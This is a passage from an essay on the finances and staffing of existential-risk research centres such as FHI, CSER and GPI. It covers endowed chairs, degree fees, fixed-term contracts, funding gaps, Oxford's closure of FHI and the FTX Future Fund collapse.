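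However, the national figures don't show that universities are unable to pay. The sector had an operating surplus of £1.37 billion, which becomes a £2.1 billion deficit only when the Office for Students adds the £3.5 billion margin for investment to their costs. The surplus on teaching without public funding also rose, from £3.3 billion to £3.6 billion, despite the fall in the number of overseas postgraduates. These are totals for the sector, and some universities are in much worse trouble than others.

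Universities in England and Northern Ireland also spent £3.26 billion on research of their own. FHI's entire 2014 budget was about 0.02 per cent of that. Much of the £3.26 billion pays for the time of academics who already have permanent posts, so a university can't simply move it to a new centre. It could make one of its next appointments in catastrophic risk, but another group would have to give up the post.

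### What universities give instead

Universities do contribute to these centres, mostly in ways that don't require a new salary. The most obvious contribution is the university's name. A researcher who writes to a minister from Cambridge will probably get more attention than one who writes from an unknown nonprofit, and donors may trust a famous university to look after their money. Doctoral students come partly because the university can award them a degree.

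A university's most valuable contribution may be its professors' time. Cambridge was already paying Huw Price as a professor when he gave half his time to CSER. Permanent academics also supervise postdocs, act as principal investigators and examine theses, and few of these hours appear in a centre's accounts.

Universities sometimes provide office space for free and sometimes charge for it. FHI's £55,000 included office rent, and Beckstead describes the £8,000 charge as payment for university services and affiliation, so FHI was in effect paying for part of what Oxford contributed.

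A university can also help raise money. Cambridge has fundraising staff in Britain and an American office, Cambridge in America, that helps US donors give tax-efficiently. A small nonprofit would have to hire people to do this. Matching funds are rarer, and even those that accompanied the Isaac Newton Trust's grant to CSER came from other donors.

### The cost of an endowed chair

Instead of waiting for the core budget to fund a permanent post, a centre can ask a donor to endow one. Each year the university spends a set share of the endowment's value, called the payout rate. The capital needed is the yearly cost of the post divided by that rate.

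Suppose a professor costs £150,000 a year, including pension, national insurance and a small research budget. At a payout rate of 4 per cent, the endowment has to be £150,000 ÷ 0.04, or £3.75 million. It has to be £5 million at 3 per cent and £3 million at 5 per cent.

The university can't spend everything the investments earn, because the professor's salary will rise. If investments return 7 per cent a year and salaries rise by 3 per cent, the university can spend about 4 per cent of the endowment each year and reinvest the rest, so that the endowment keeps up with the salary. If it spends 5 per cent, the endowment grows more slowly than the salary, and the university eventually has to make up the difference or leave the post empty for a while.

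The same calculation shows why few centres have tried to endow their whole budgets. At a 4 per cent annual payout, endowing one FHI researcher at £77,000 a year would have required £1.9 million. Endowing FHI's whole 2014 budget of £700,000 would have required £17.5 million, about four times what its main backers gave it between 2006 and 2016.

A donor who endows research also gets much less of it in the early years. The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million paid for about £1 million of work a year for ten years. As an endowment paying out 4 per cent a year, it would have provided £400,000 a year indefinitely, but would have taken 25 years to fund as much research in total, leaving aside inflation and growth. A donor who expects the greatest danger from AI within ten years might sensibly prefer to spend the money now.

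Cambridge's Stephen Hawking Professorship of Cosmology is a useful example because its terms are public. Varsity's *Controversial Stephen Hawking professorship confirmed* reports a gift of $6 million, with $2 million for the core endowment and $4 million for an extra salary payment of up to £67,000 a year. Critics said the extra payment would double a Cambridge professor's basic pay. The university's governing body approved the post by 746 votes to 606.

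If the critics were right, basic pay was also about £67,000. At 4 per cent, the core endowment would have produced $80,000 a year, or about £48,000 at the exchange rate in Beckstead's notes. That would not have covered the basic salary, let alone pension and national insurance. Unless the payout was much higher, the university would have had to add its own money to a chair backed by a $6 million gift.

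The Hawking chair also had an established department to join. Cambridge University Reporter's *establishment of a Stephen W. Hawking Professorship of Cosmology* (2013) argued for the chair by citing the department's existing strength in cosmology. Cambridge normally asks one of its schools (groups of faculties) to make an academic case for a new chair. A chair in a subject without a department needs a school willing to make that case.

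Some professorships are not permanent. A report by the University of Cambridge's General Board describes a chair in cancer imaging that would end when its first holder left. A hospital trust would pay half the cost, and a cancer centre would give £50,000 a year for five years. For another chair, the university would hold the gift on trust and consider anyone who worked in the general field named in the chair's title. Terms like these give a new subject some protection, because the university can't easily use the money to hire someone in a different subject.

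CSER now has an endowed chair, the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. The donor, Carl Feinberg, made his money developing software for global markets and also supports theoretical physics. According to the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, he learned about CSER through his friend Martin Rees and discussed the gift with Rees and Matthew Connelly, then the centre's director. A personal connection mattered here, as it did with James Martin's money at Oxford.

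The university describes the gift only as a "multi-million-dollar endowment". At a payout rate of 4 per cent, $3 million would produce $120,000 a year, which might not cover all the costs of a Cambridge professor. An endowment of $6 million would produce $240,000 a year, which could pay for a professor and some research, but not a team of postdocs.

Rees called the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University". S.M. Amadae, who followed Connelly as director, hopes it will encourage other donors to give on the same scale. A permanent professor can supervise students, apply for grants and continue work on the subject between projects, but the rest of the staff will still need other funding. The post is in the School of Arts and Humanities, according to the University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation*, so CSER's work now has a formal place there.

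### The cost of a degree course

CSER has also started teaching a master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, which admitted its first students in 2025. A degree course brings in fees every year and gives the university a reason to employ permanent staff to teach it.

The money available for research is what remains of the fees after teaching costs. Suppose a course charges each student £20,000. Lecturers, an administrator and rooms cost £150,000 a year, however many students enrol. Supervision, marking and university services cost another £6,000 per student, which leaves £14,000 from each student to put towards the fixed costs.

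| Students | Fees | Teaching costs | Left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £200,000 | £210,000 | –£10,000 |
| 15 | £300,000 | £240,000 | £60,000 |
| 20 | £400,000 | £270,000 | £130,000 |
| 25 | £500,000 | £300,000 | £200,000 |

The numbers are invented, but with 20 students, fees cover 148 per cent of costs, close to the average of 147 per cent for all teaching without public funding in England and Northern Ireland. If a permanent researcher costs £100,000 a year, the course needs 18 students every year to pay for one. It can pay for part of a lecturer's time with far fewer students, because the £150,000 already includes the hours lecturers spend teaching.

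This income can change quickly. If the number of students fell by 15 per cent, from 20 to 17, roughly matching the national fall in overseas taught postgraduates, the amount left for research would drop by almost a third, from £130,000 to £88,000. That would no longer cover the researcher's £100,000 cost.

The university may also keep some or all of the surplus, and might spend it on another department's research, just as surpluses elsewhere have helped to support centres like CSER. The centre could still benefit, because a successful course is a good argument for a lectureship. But its staff have to design and advertise the course before any fees arrive, and they will have less time for research, at least until the university hires more people.

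An endowed chair could give a degree course a teacher whose post doesn't depend on next year's grant applications, and the course could help pay for colleagues the endowment can't support. CSER has both, but its course is too new to show how many posts it can sustain.

### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

When CSER joined the Institute for Technology and Humanity in 2023, it had neither the chair nor the degree course. CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) reports that Cambridge's vice-chancellor, Deborah Prentice, welcomed the institute as part of the university's response to the risks of new technology, but mentions no new permanent posts.

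Even CSER's most senior post depended on an outside funder. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* records a $1 million grant and says the institute's support paid for Connelly's five-year post as director, which began in July 2023. It also says that CSER couldn't have recruited a director without this help.

The arrangement could still make core posts easier to obtain, because the institute's three centres can share administrators and teach together, and a lecturer can contribute to more than one centre. The institute is also now the obvious body to pay for a specialist in AI ethics when a department wants one. Its new teaching posts may be a first sign that core posts are becoming easier to obtain, but neither of the two known assistant professors is at CSER.

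CSER's clearest gains in permanence are the chair, which Feinberg endowed, and the MPhil, which students pay for. The University of Cambridge still asks the public to donate to the centre by card or direct debit on its fundraising page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

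## What does short-term money do to the staff?

An endowed chair secures one professor's job, but many other people at a centre such as CSER are on fixed-term contracts. CSER's staff list in January 2025 included many research associates and senior research associates, who normally have a doctorate but not a lectureship. It also included a director, a deputy director, two co-ordinators, a personal assistant and a project manager.

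CSER has offered fixed-term jobs at every level. The table gives the terms of seven advertisements, from CSER's *Research Associate/Senior Research Associate in Public Policy for Global Risk (Fixed Term)* (2019) to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026).

| Post at CSER | Advertised | Length of funding |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher in public policy | 2019 | until November 2022 |
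| Deputy director | 2021 | three years |
| Two assistant professors | 2024 | four years |
| Director | 2024 | one year |
| Part-time research assistant | 2025 | one year |
| Assistant professor | early 2026 | three years |
| Research assistant or associate | April 2026 | until July 2029 |

The assistant professors teach CSER's new master's degree. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024) offered two people four-year jobs designing the course and doing most of the teaching. The university later advertised for another assistant professor, to start by September 2026. The course already had students by then, but the university had funds for only three years "in the first instance". At least five of the seven advertisements use that phrase, which means the job may continue if someone finds more money. In this case, the money could come from student fees.

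In 2024-25, 64 per cent of research-only staff at British universities were on fixed-term contracts, compared with about 6 per cent of academics who both teach and do research, according to Sahin (2026), *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce*. At Oxford, the figure for research staff was 88 per cent in 2021-22. The Oxford figure comes from *New report exposes 'gig-economy' reality of prestigious university research departments* by UCU, the main union for British academics, and the year from EdCentral's *Top universities use gig economy employment practices for researchers*.

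FHI's contracts were ordinary by those standards. But a typical laboratory has a permanent professor who stays when the postdocs leave, while in 2014 the funding for the FHI director's own salary was about to run out.

### Who got a second contract at FHI

Sandberg estimates that FHI offered about 30 per cent of its hires an extension when their first contract ran out. This fits the institute's aim of taking chances on unusual people. Sandberg adds that the two- and three-year contracts favoured people who "truly loved the intellectual work" over careerists.

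Oxford limited how unusual FHI's hires could be. Academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg says it was practically impossible to hire anyone without a conventional background, such as a postdoc at an elite university. This sometimes kept FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

For the staff, the same estimate means that about seven in ten had no offer to stay after two or three years. Personal circumstances, as well as love of the work, probably affected who accepted such terms. A researcher with savings and no children can risk a two-year job more easily than one with a mortgage, or one whose visa depends on having an employer. Sandberg can describe only the people who came, so his account leaves out anyone who didn't apply because the contract was short.

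The 30 per cent also covers several different situations. FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018, gave young researchers two years to learn and try out ideas, so they were expected to leave at the end. Others may have left because they had a better offer, lost their funding, or wanted to stay when the faculty had frozen hiring. We can't tell from the figure how many people FHI tried out and decided not to keep.

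Short contracts also mean more recruitment. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak. If all of them had been on first contracts of three years, about 13 contracts would have ended each year, and the institute would have needed to replace nine people. Each replacement would have required an advertisement, an interview panel and months for the new person to learn how the institute worked.

A few people stayed much longer. The philosopher Toby Ord was at FHI in 2007 and still there in 2020, when he published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers. In 2014 his funding was due to come from the Leverhulme grant on population ethics. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* took about five years to write. Neither book could easily have been written during one two-year contract, so FHI's best-known work depended on the few people who stayed.

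### The four-year rule

In Britain, under *The Fixed-term Employees (Prevention of Less Favourable Treatment) Regulations 2002*, an employee on a fixed-term contract can become permanent after four years of continuous employment. The rule applies only if the employer has renewed the contract or the employee has had an earlier one, so a single five-year contract doesn't trigger it.

Suppose a university gives a researcher a three-year contract and then a two-year extension. One year into the extension, after four years' employment, the researcher becomes a permanent employee and the extension's end date no longer applies, unless the university had an objective reason for using another fixed term.

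A 2024 Employment Appeal Tribunal case illustrates why that exception matters. didlaw's *Fixed-term route to permanent employment* (2024) reports that the tribunal upheld a decision against permanent status for a worker at University College London Hospitals who had been on successive fixed-term contracts for more than four years. The worker claimed to have been doing basically the same job throughout, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Checking a contract*. The employer was a hospital trust, so the case doesn't settle what would happen to a postdoc, but it shows that four years of service isn't enough by itself.

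A permanent contract doesn't fund the researcher's salary. If the grant ends and the department has no other money, the university can still make the researcher redundant, as long as it follows a fair procedure. The rule may discourage a cautious department from offering an extension, because the department would then have to justify the new end date or treat the researcher as permanent. A centre that wanted to keep the researcher would have to persuade the department to take that risk.

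The union wants a different protection, a two-year minimum for research contracts. FHI's contracts would have met it, but the one-year assistant's job that CSER (2025) advertised would not. According to Grove's *Give researchers two-year minimum contracts, UCU manifesto urges*, the employers' association replied that universities were using fewer fixed-term research contracts and that the remaining ones were usually tied to outside funding. Sahin's figures only partly support this. Universities had 1,930 more research-only posts in 2024-25 than in the year before, but 75 per cent of the additional ones were fixed-term, a higher share than among research staff as a whole.

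### A director for one year

The Future of Life Institute's grant let CSER offer Matthew Connelly five years as director, one of the longest contracts at the centre. In its advertisement for the post, CSER said it expected its fundraising to include money for extending the director's term. The director was also in charge of fundraising, so a director who wanted to stay beyond five years would have to help raise their own salary.

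Connelly left early for another job, not because the money ran out. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) explains that he had the chance to become Vice Dean for AI Initiatives at Columbia University. CSER was looking for his successor less than a year and a half after he started. Even when a post has long-term funding, the person in it may still leave for a better job.

CSER initially offered the next director only one year. It said the year would give the centre time to argue for a permanent post, which would depend on the success of the new master's degree. CSER didn't say in the advertisement what happened to the money for the rest of Connelly's five years.

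Few senior academics would give up a permanent job for a one-year contract, and CSER seems to have realised this. It said the director could work part-time or come on secondment, meaning that another employer lends the person and keeps their job open. S.M. Amadae took over as director in March 2025, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* still describes her as a tenured political scientist at the University of Helsinki. A centre that can offer its director only a year therefore has to look mainly for people who already have secure jobs at other universities.

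### Between two grants

A researcher's contract may end in August when the next grant doesn't start until January. FHI used some of its reserves to keep two researchers employed through such gaps. Beckstead recorded the basic cost of a researcher as £55,000 a year, which is about £9,200 a month for two. The extra £50,000 that FHI wanted for this purpose would have kept both for about five and a half months.

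Reserves work only if few people need them at once. FHI's £100,000 would have paid two researchers for almost eleven months, but all nine for less than two and a half. If its two large projects had both ended without replacements, the institute would soon have had to choose whom to keep. A larger reserve was also hard to build, because a centre can save unrestricted donations but normally can't set aside part of a restricted grant to pay someone after the project ends.

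Researchers can reduce the risk of a funding gap by applying early for their next grant. Slides from a conference of the American research organisation NBER give the time to get a grant as 8 to 20 months from the NIH and one to two years from its Canadian counterpart. To get NIH money before a two-year contract ended, a researcher would need to apply between the fourth and sixteenth months, depending on the wait. In the fourth month, they would have few results from their current project to put in the application.

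Many postdocs can't apply for grants themselves. A university promises the funder that the principal investigator will lead the work, so it usually wants someone whose contract lasts as long as the project. If a postdoc designs a three-year study to start in September but their job ends in June, the university can't name them as its leader, even though the grant would pay their salary for those three years.

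If a senior colleague understands the subject and has time, they can apply instead. Some funders offer fellowships that researchers can apply for themselves, but these often require a promise of support from a university or mentor.

Applying through a colleague can also affect a postdoc's later career, because the official record credits the colleague with the grant. When Cambridge advertised for assistant professors in 2024, it sought experience of fundraising and leading joint research, among other things. A postdoc who has done this work without the title has to explain it in a covering letter.

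The people who got those jobs could lead grants, and Cambridge expected them to, but their contracts lasted only four years. A three-year project would have had to start in the first year to finish before the contracts ended, and that year they also had to design a degree course.

### Why administrators are so hard to fund

FHI's administrators were harder to fund through grants than its researchers, who could at least describe their work in an application. Every project needed the administrators' work, but none would fully pay for it. In 2014, according to Beckstead's notes, the institute had two project managers, half of an administrator's time and half of a personal assistant's. They organised events, promoted research, raised money and managed the affairs of 16 researchers, associates and regular collaborators. The project managers also did some research.

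Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), thought it had too few staff. Part of his job was to handle management and meetings with funders so that Bostrom didn't have to, and he believed more staff would substantially increase everyone's output, including Bostrom's. FHI had recently found two very good candidates for project manager but could afford only one.

Funders have understandable reasons to leave these jobs out of a grant. A foundation that pays for a study of engineered pandemics can judge the study when it appears, but it can't easily see what another grants officer contributed. Many funders also treat administration as an overhead, and the university's central offices have first claim on overheads. At FHI, a funder's 10 per cent for overheads wouldn't have covered Oxford's charge, let alone an assistant.

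An administrator whose salary is split equally among six grants loses a sixth of it when one grant ends, even though the work of reporting on the other five stays the same. If the administrator leaves, the centre loses the person who knows which form the finance office wants and which funder will agree to an extension.

General support can pay for such jobs, and a large project can include a manager, as CSER's Templeton project did. Student fees may also pay for them. CSER has hired a co-ordinator for its degree course, but this job was also fixed-term (University of Cambridge, *Postgraduate Co-ordinator (Fixed Term)*).

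FHI kept running partly because its administrators were exceptionally committed. Sandberg quotes Bostrom recalling a Yale law graduate who volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks, and another colleague who worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. Bostrom meant this as praise, but it also suggests that the institute was understaffed, and a centre can't plan on finding people who will work like that.

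### What late money does to a career

Research on medical laboratories shows more clearly how funding gaps affect people. Much of it concerns the R01, the standard NIH grant for an independent laboratory. An R01 usually lasts four or five years. The scientist can then apply to renew it, but even a successful renewal may arrive late.

Tham (2023), in *Science interrupted*, found that laboratories whose funding was delayed cut their spending by half on average, from three months before the delay to a year after it. In the worst month they cut it by more than 90 per cent. Most of the reduction was in total pay to employees, although laboratories with other grants protected their staff to some extent.

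Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked university payment records to American tax and earnings records to see where laboratory employees went on to work. The payment records came from 33 universities that received about a third of federal research money, according to Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding*. The researchers studied only laboratories that eventually got their renewal, which excluded people whose projects the NIH had rejected. They compared people whose money came more than 30 days late with people whose money came on time.

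They used a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how much each group's situation changed after the renewal was due and compares the two changes. If one group had better jobs before the delay, that alone doesn't affect the result. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without the delay.

For people in laboratories with a single R01, a funding delay raised the probability of not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40 per cent, which implies a rise from about 7.5 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* also uses the 2020 census and publication records to trace these additional people without American jobs. About half seem to have left the country permanently, and they were 90 per cent less likely to publish in a given year. The effects were larger for postdocs and graduate students.

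Most people stayed in the American workforce through a delay, but for the few who didn't, the damage often lasted much longer than the funding gap. These delays also occurred in a large field with thousands of laboratories, where the late grant eventually arrived. FHI and CSER often had to find a new grant, and a rejection would presumably do more harm than a late renewal.

The size of the effect at a risk centre is harder to estimate. The field has fewer employers, so someone who loses a job may have to leave the field. But a centre that spends mainly on salaries doesn't have to keep a laboratory running, and a small reserve can keep its staff employed for a while. The finding that other grants softened the cuts probably applies to risk centres too. In 2014 FHI depended on two projects, which made its position closer to that of a laboratory with a single R01 than its list of funders suggests.

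Funding gaps can also affect people who never get hired. The NBER slides report interviews with six heads of laboratories, one of whom had "lost some really good people". David Cheresh, a cancer researcher in San Diego, said the NIH's uncertainty affected his willingness to hire. Six interviews can't show how common this is, but a centre director with eight months of funding left would have the same reason to delay hiring.

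### Pay, and where people go

The CSER job advertised in April 2026 pays £37,694 to £46,049 a year with a doctorate and £31,236 to £35,608 without one. In 2024 the centre sought assistant professors at a starting salary of £45,585 to £57,696. These are ordinary British university salaries. Sahin found that nearly 80 per cent of full-time research-only staff earned less than £52,183, while 58 per cent of all full-time academics earned more than that.

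Other employers offer different combinations of pay and security.

Large AI companies pay experienced technical researchers several times a Cambridge postdoc's salary, and often give them shares. Their contracts are usually open-ended, though American companies can generally dismiss people at short notice. Government institutes that need the same technical skills can pay specialists more than a university would but, like universities, sometimes hire on fixed terms. An independent nonprofit can set its own salaries and decide how long to keep someone, within the limits of its grants.

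An open-ended contract at a nonprofit isn't always safer than a fixed term at a university. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American nonprofit founded in 2011, finished 2024 with its smallest team ever, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2024). Co-founder Tony Barrett, its director of research since the beginning, had just left for a post in the US Department of Homeland Security. A CSER researcher with funds until July 2029 could well be more secure than someone on a permanent contract at an organisation that small.

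Whether someone leaves also depends on their subject. A machine-learning researcher at a risk centre can probably find a better-paid job in industry, and may already have an offer. A philosopher or historian of technology has fewer such employers and may accept several short contracts. A centre on short-term money is therefore likely to lose its technical staff first, even if everyone there is equally worried about their job.

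Connelly, Barrett and Zhijing Jin, the former donor-funded student who became an assistant professor at Toronto, all moved to jobs where they could still work on risk or AI. People who leave research altogether are less likely to appear in an annual report, so these cases may make the outcomes look better than they are. Universities often don't know what happened to their former staff either. When UCU asked 103 British institutions what happened to research staff when their contracts ended, 30 per cent couldn't say whether they had redeployed those staff.

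## What happens when the university or the donor withdraws?

A research centre at a university depends on a donor to pay its staff and on the university to employ them, and it can lose either. When Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2024, a large part of the institute's biggest grant was still unspent. Groups that relied on the FTX Future Fund lost their donor to bankruptcy in 2022, although their universities would have gone on employing people.

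### How FHI shrank

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was unrestricted and 19 times the institute's 2014 budget. Sandberg writes that it came from the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Researchers set up their own teams, including one on biosafety, and the institute paid for doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. Shortly before the pandemic, it had about 40 staff and was putting desks wherever they would fit.

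If each of the 40 had cost £77,000 a year, Beckstead's 2014 figure for a researcher with travel and support, FHI would have needed about £3.1 million a year, and the £13.3 million would have lasted a little over four years. Sandberg doesn't say exactly how much of it FHI spent, or what happened to the rest.

In late 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring staff or raising money. Ough, whose magazine receives funding from Open Philanthropy, reports that this shocked the institute. Every former staff member he interviewed believed the restrictions were meant to throttle its work. The faculty later allowed some exceptions, but FHI had to negotiate each one.

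A hiring freeze is especially damaging to an institute whose staff have short contracts. Suppose 40 people have three-year contracts that end at evenly spaced times. If the institute can't renew contracts or replace anyone, it has about 27 staff after one year, 13 after two and none after three, without the university dismissing anyone. FHI's decline was less regular. Its largest team left in 2021 to become the Centre for the Governance of AI, and by June 2022 the institute was back to its 2017 size.

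FHI also had trouble accepting money for new projects. Jan Kulveit, one of its researchers, had led a project to forecast the first wave of COVID-19, and he wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but Oxford found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit needed to hire software engineers from outside the university, so he couldn't go ahead.

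The administrators who had kept the institute running were leaving too. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs, left in June 2022, and the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its website that year.

In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an email containing racist remarks that he had sent to a mailing list in 1996. A critic had found the email and was about to publish it. The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting colleagues or doing any work for FHI. Ough was told that the university wouldn't discuss the institute's future with the staff, because that was a matter for the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. He returned to work after about seven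 months away.

Later that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, according to FHI's closing notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, learned in March 2024 that it was closing when a university IT worker told him he would have to return his computer. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April.

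### Why did Oxford close it?

FHI's staff blamed slow and rigid administration, and often cited the 308 emails about one small grant. Bostrom told Ough that the faculty was used to replacing one retired teacher of ancient philosophy with another, while FHI wanted to change its plans as new questions came up. Sandberg added that it was nearly impossible to hire a senior researcher whose subject belonged to another faculty. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, Bostrom also complained of a "pressure to conform".

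The faculty has said very little in public, but Ough found several things that had annoyed the university. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. They bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These were small matters, but they seem to have added up. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed the institute, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

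FHI and its faculty also valued different work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the faculty cared about much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. Ough thinks the gap widened when the institute began to receive money with fewer conditions. In its early years, FHI had to publish academic papers to satisfy its funders, and those papers also made sense to other philosophers. Open Philanthropy's money removed much of that pressure, which gave researchers the freedom they wanted but less reason to produce work their faculty respected.

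By then FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, and it employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. A philosophy professor might reasonably have asked why administrators should spend so much time on a group with little connection to the faculty's teaching or research.

Sandberg accepts part of the blame. He writes that FHI didn't invest enough in university politics and several times misjudged how others at Oxford would take its messages. It also struggled to replace its informal structure as it grew.

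Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's programme for young researchers, made similar criticisms when he resigned in August 2021. In his letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom believes it set FHI back administratively by about a year. FHI had also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. According to the staff, this was badly received.

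In a brief statement printed in the Oxford Times article *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, a spokesperson said that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI as a result. The spokesperson recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere at Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and that the 1996 email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. The faculty has not published its own reasons, and Chris Timpson, who became its chair in 2018, declined to comment to Ough.

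Most of the detail therefore comes from people who worked at FHI. Oxford's archive record for Sandberg's account lists FHI as the publisher and 12 April 2024, four days before the closure, as the deposit date. His admissions of failure are probably more reliable than his complaints, because he had little reason to invent them. Ough did more to find out what the university thought, but nearly all the people he names had worked at the institute.

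Lack of capacity is a believable reason for a faculty that was smaller than one of its own institutes. It could also explain the freeze on fundraising, since every new grant brings more paperwork. But FHI had a large unrestricted grant and could presumably have used some of it to pay for more administrators.

The faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which didn't have the same trouble. GPI reported in its *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* that it had recruited three philosophy postdocs in autumn 2020, about when FHI's freeze began, and that they started work between August 2021 and January 2022. Ough describes GPI as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. The faculty could evidently hire for a new institute with unusual interests, so its poor relationship with FHI was probably a large part of FHI's trouble.

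Looking for a solution, FHI's senior staff discussed handing the management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. None of these plans worked. Staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford, and they suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics.

Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. An independent institute could have started then with many of the 40 staff, but perhaps not with Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant. Oxford had accepted the grant, so FHI would have needed the university and Open Philanthropy to agree on what to do with the remaining money.

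### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. In 2022 his FTX Future Fund began giving grants for causes including AI risk and pandemics. Nick Beckstead, who had recorded FHI's finances in 2014, ran the fund.

By this time FHI had moved to Trajan House, which it shared with GPI and several effective altruist charities. Ough describes a summer when half the building seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning his giving. FHI staff were among the travellers, and the institute had particular reason to hope for his support because it was losing people.

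FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Beckstead and his colleagues resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Open Philanthropy reportedly invited groups that had lost money to apply to it. Its money would have helped some of them survive, but it also made them more dependent on what was already the field's largest donor.

A donor's bankruptcy can do more damage than the ordinary end of a grant, because researchers may have to return money they have already received. Under American law, the people managing a bankrupt company can try to recover certain payments from the two years before it failed, so that they can repay its creditors. A research group still waiting for a grant loses only future income, while one with the money in the bank has to decide whether it is safe to spend. A group that has already spent its grant on salaries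 is in the worst position, because it might have to repay money it no longer has.

The fund had reportedly promised $1.5 million for a mathematician at Cornell and his students to work on AI safety. Stanford had reportedly received about $5.5 million from FTX and its foundation, mostly for research on preventing pandemics, and said it would return all the money.

Stanford could repay $5.5 million without closing anything. Its size also protected the researchers, at least for a while, because their contracts were with the university, not FTX. A small charity might have had to dismiss everyone. Effective Ventures, a charity that included the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, also agreed to return its FTX donations, according to the headline of Protos' *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*. It reportedly repaid about $27 million.

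FHI's freeze on fundraising would have made it hard to accept a large grant from FTX, which may have spared the institute a dispute over repayment. But FHI's links with effective altruism were well known, and Ough writes that the FTX scandal damaged its reputation anyway, two months before Bostrom published his email.

### Why did the Global Priorities Institute close?

GPI studied how to do the most good, mainly through philosophy and economics, and later psychology. Its researchers wrote about existential risk, economic growth under advanced AI, and whether AI systems could have interests of their own. GPI began in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*.

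Open Philanthropy continued to support it with a grant of £2,065,000 and two more totalling £2,395,000, all for operating costs. With the first £2 million, that makes about £6.5 million, not counting a grant from August 2022.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, after seven and a half years. Its *History of GPI* lists the staff's publications and invites readers to sign up for news of any future project with the same mission, but doesn't explain the closure. Neither Oxford nor the institute's donors seem to have given a public reason.

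There is little sign that Oxford pushed GPI out as it had FHI. GPI was still publishing and hiring long after FHI had lost most of its staff. Its jobs also fitted the university's usual pattern. For example, its *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* post offered a four-year contract on Oxford's normal pay scale, through the Faculty of Philosophy and in partnership with the economics department.

A lack of money is a more likely cause, though the evidence is thin. GPI depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which made its last two known awards to the institute after February 2023. If those awards were meant to last about two years, they could have run out around the time GPI closed. By late 2024 GPI's director, Eva Vivalt, was saying that funding had become harder to get. She also said that outsiders overestimated the institute's reliance on Open Philanthropy, and that GPI had scaled back one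 fellowship programme mainly to save researchers' time.

GPI was also losing its director. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, had led it in its first years. Her successor, Vivalt, was an economist on leave from the University of Toronto. She wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she would return there that autumn to teach. When she resigned for personal reasons, one of GPI's philosophers took over for a time. Perhaps GPI closed because nobody with the right standing wanted to spend several years raising money for an institute on fixed-term contracts, which could happen without either the university or the donor withdrawing.

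GPI's closest partner outside the university, the Forethought Foundation, had already closed. The philosopher William MacAskill founded it in 2018 as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it shut down in 2024, according to EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*. He later co-founded a separate organisation, Forethought Research. Independent projects in this field can therefore end as quickly as university institutes, though their founders may find it easier to start again.

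### Ways round the university

The Governance of AI Program, which Allan Dafoe had joined FHI in 2017 to set up, left Oxford altogether in 2021. By then it was the institute's largest team. Sandberg says it left to escape the restrictions of the faculty's administration. As the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, it could hire staff without asking philosophers to sit on the panel.

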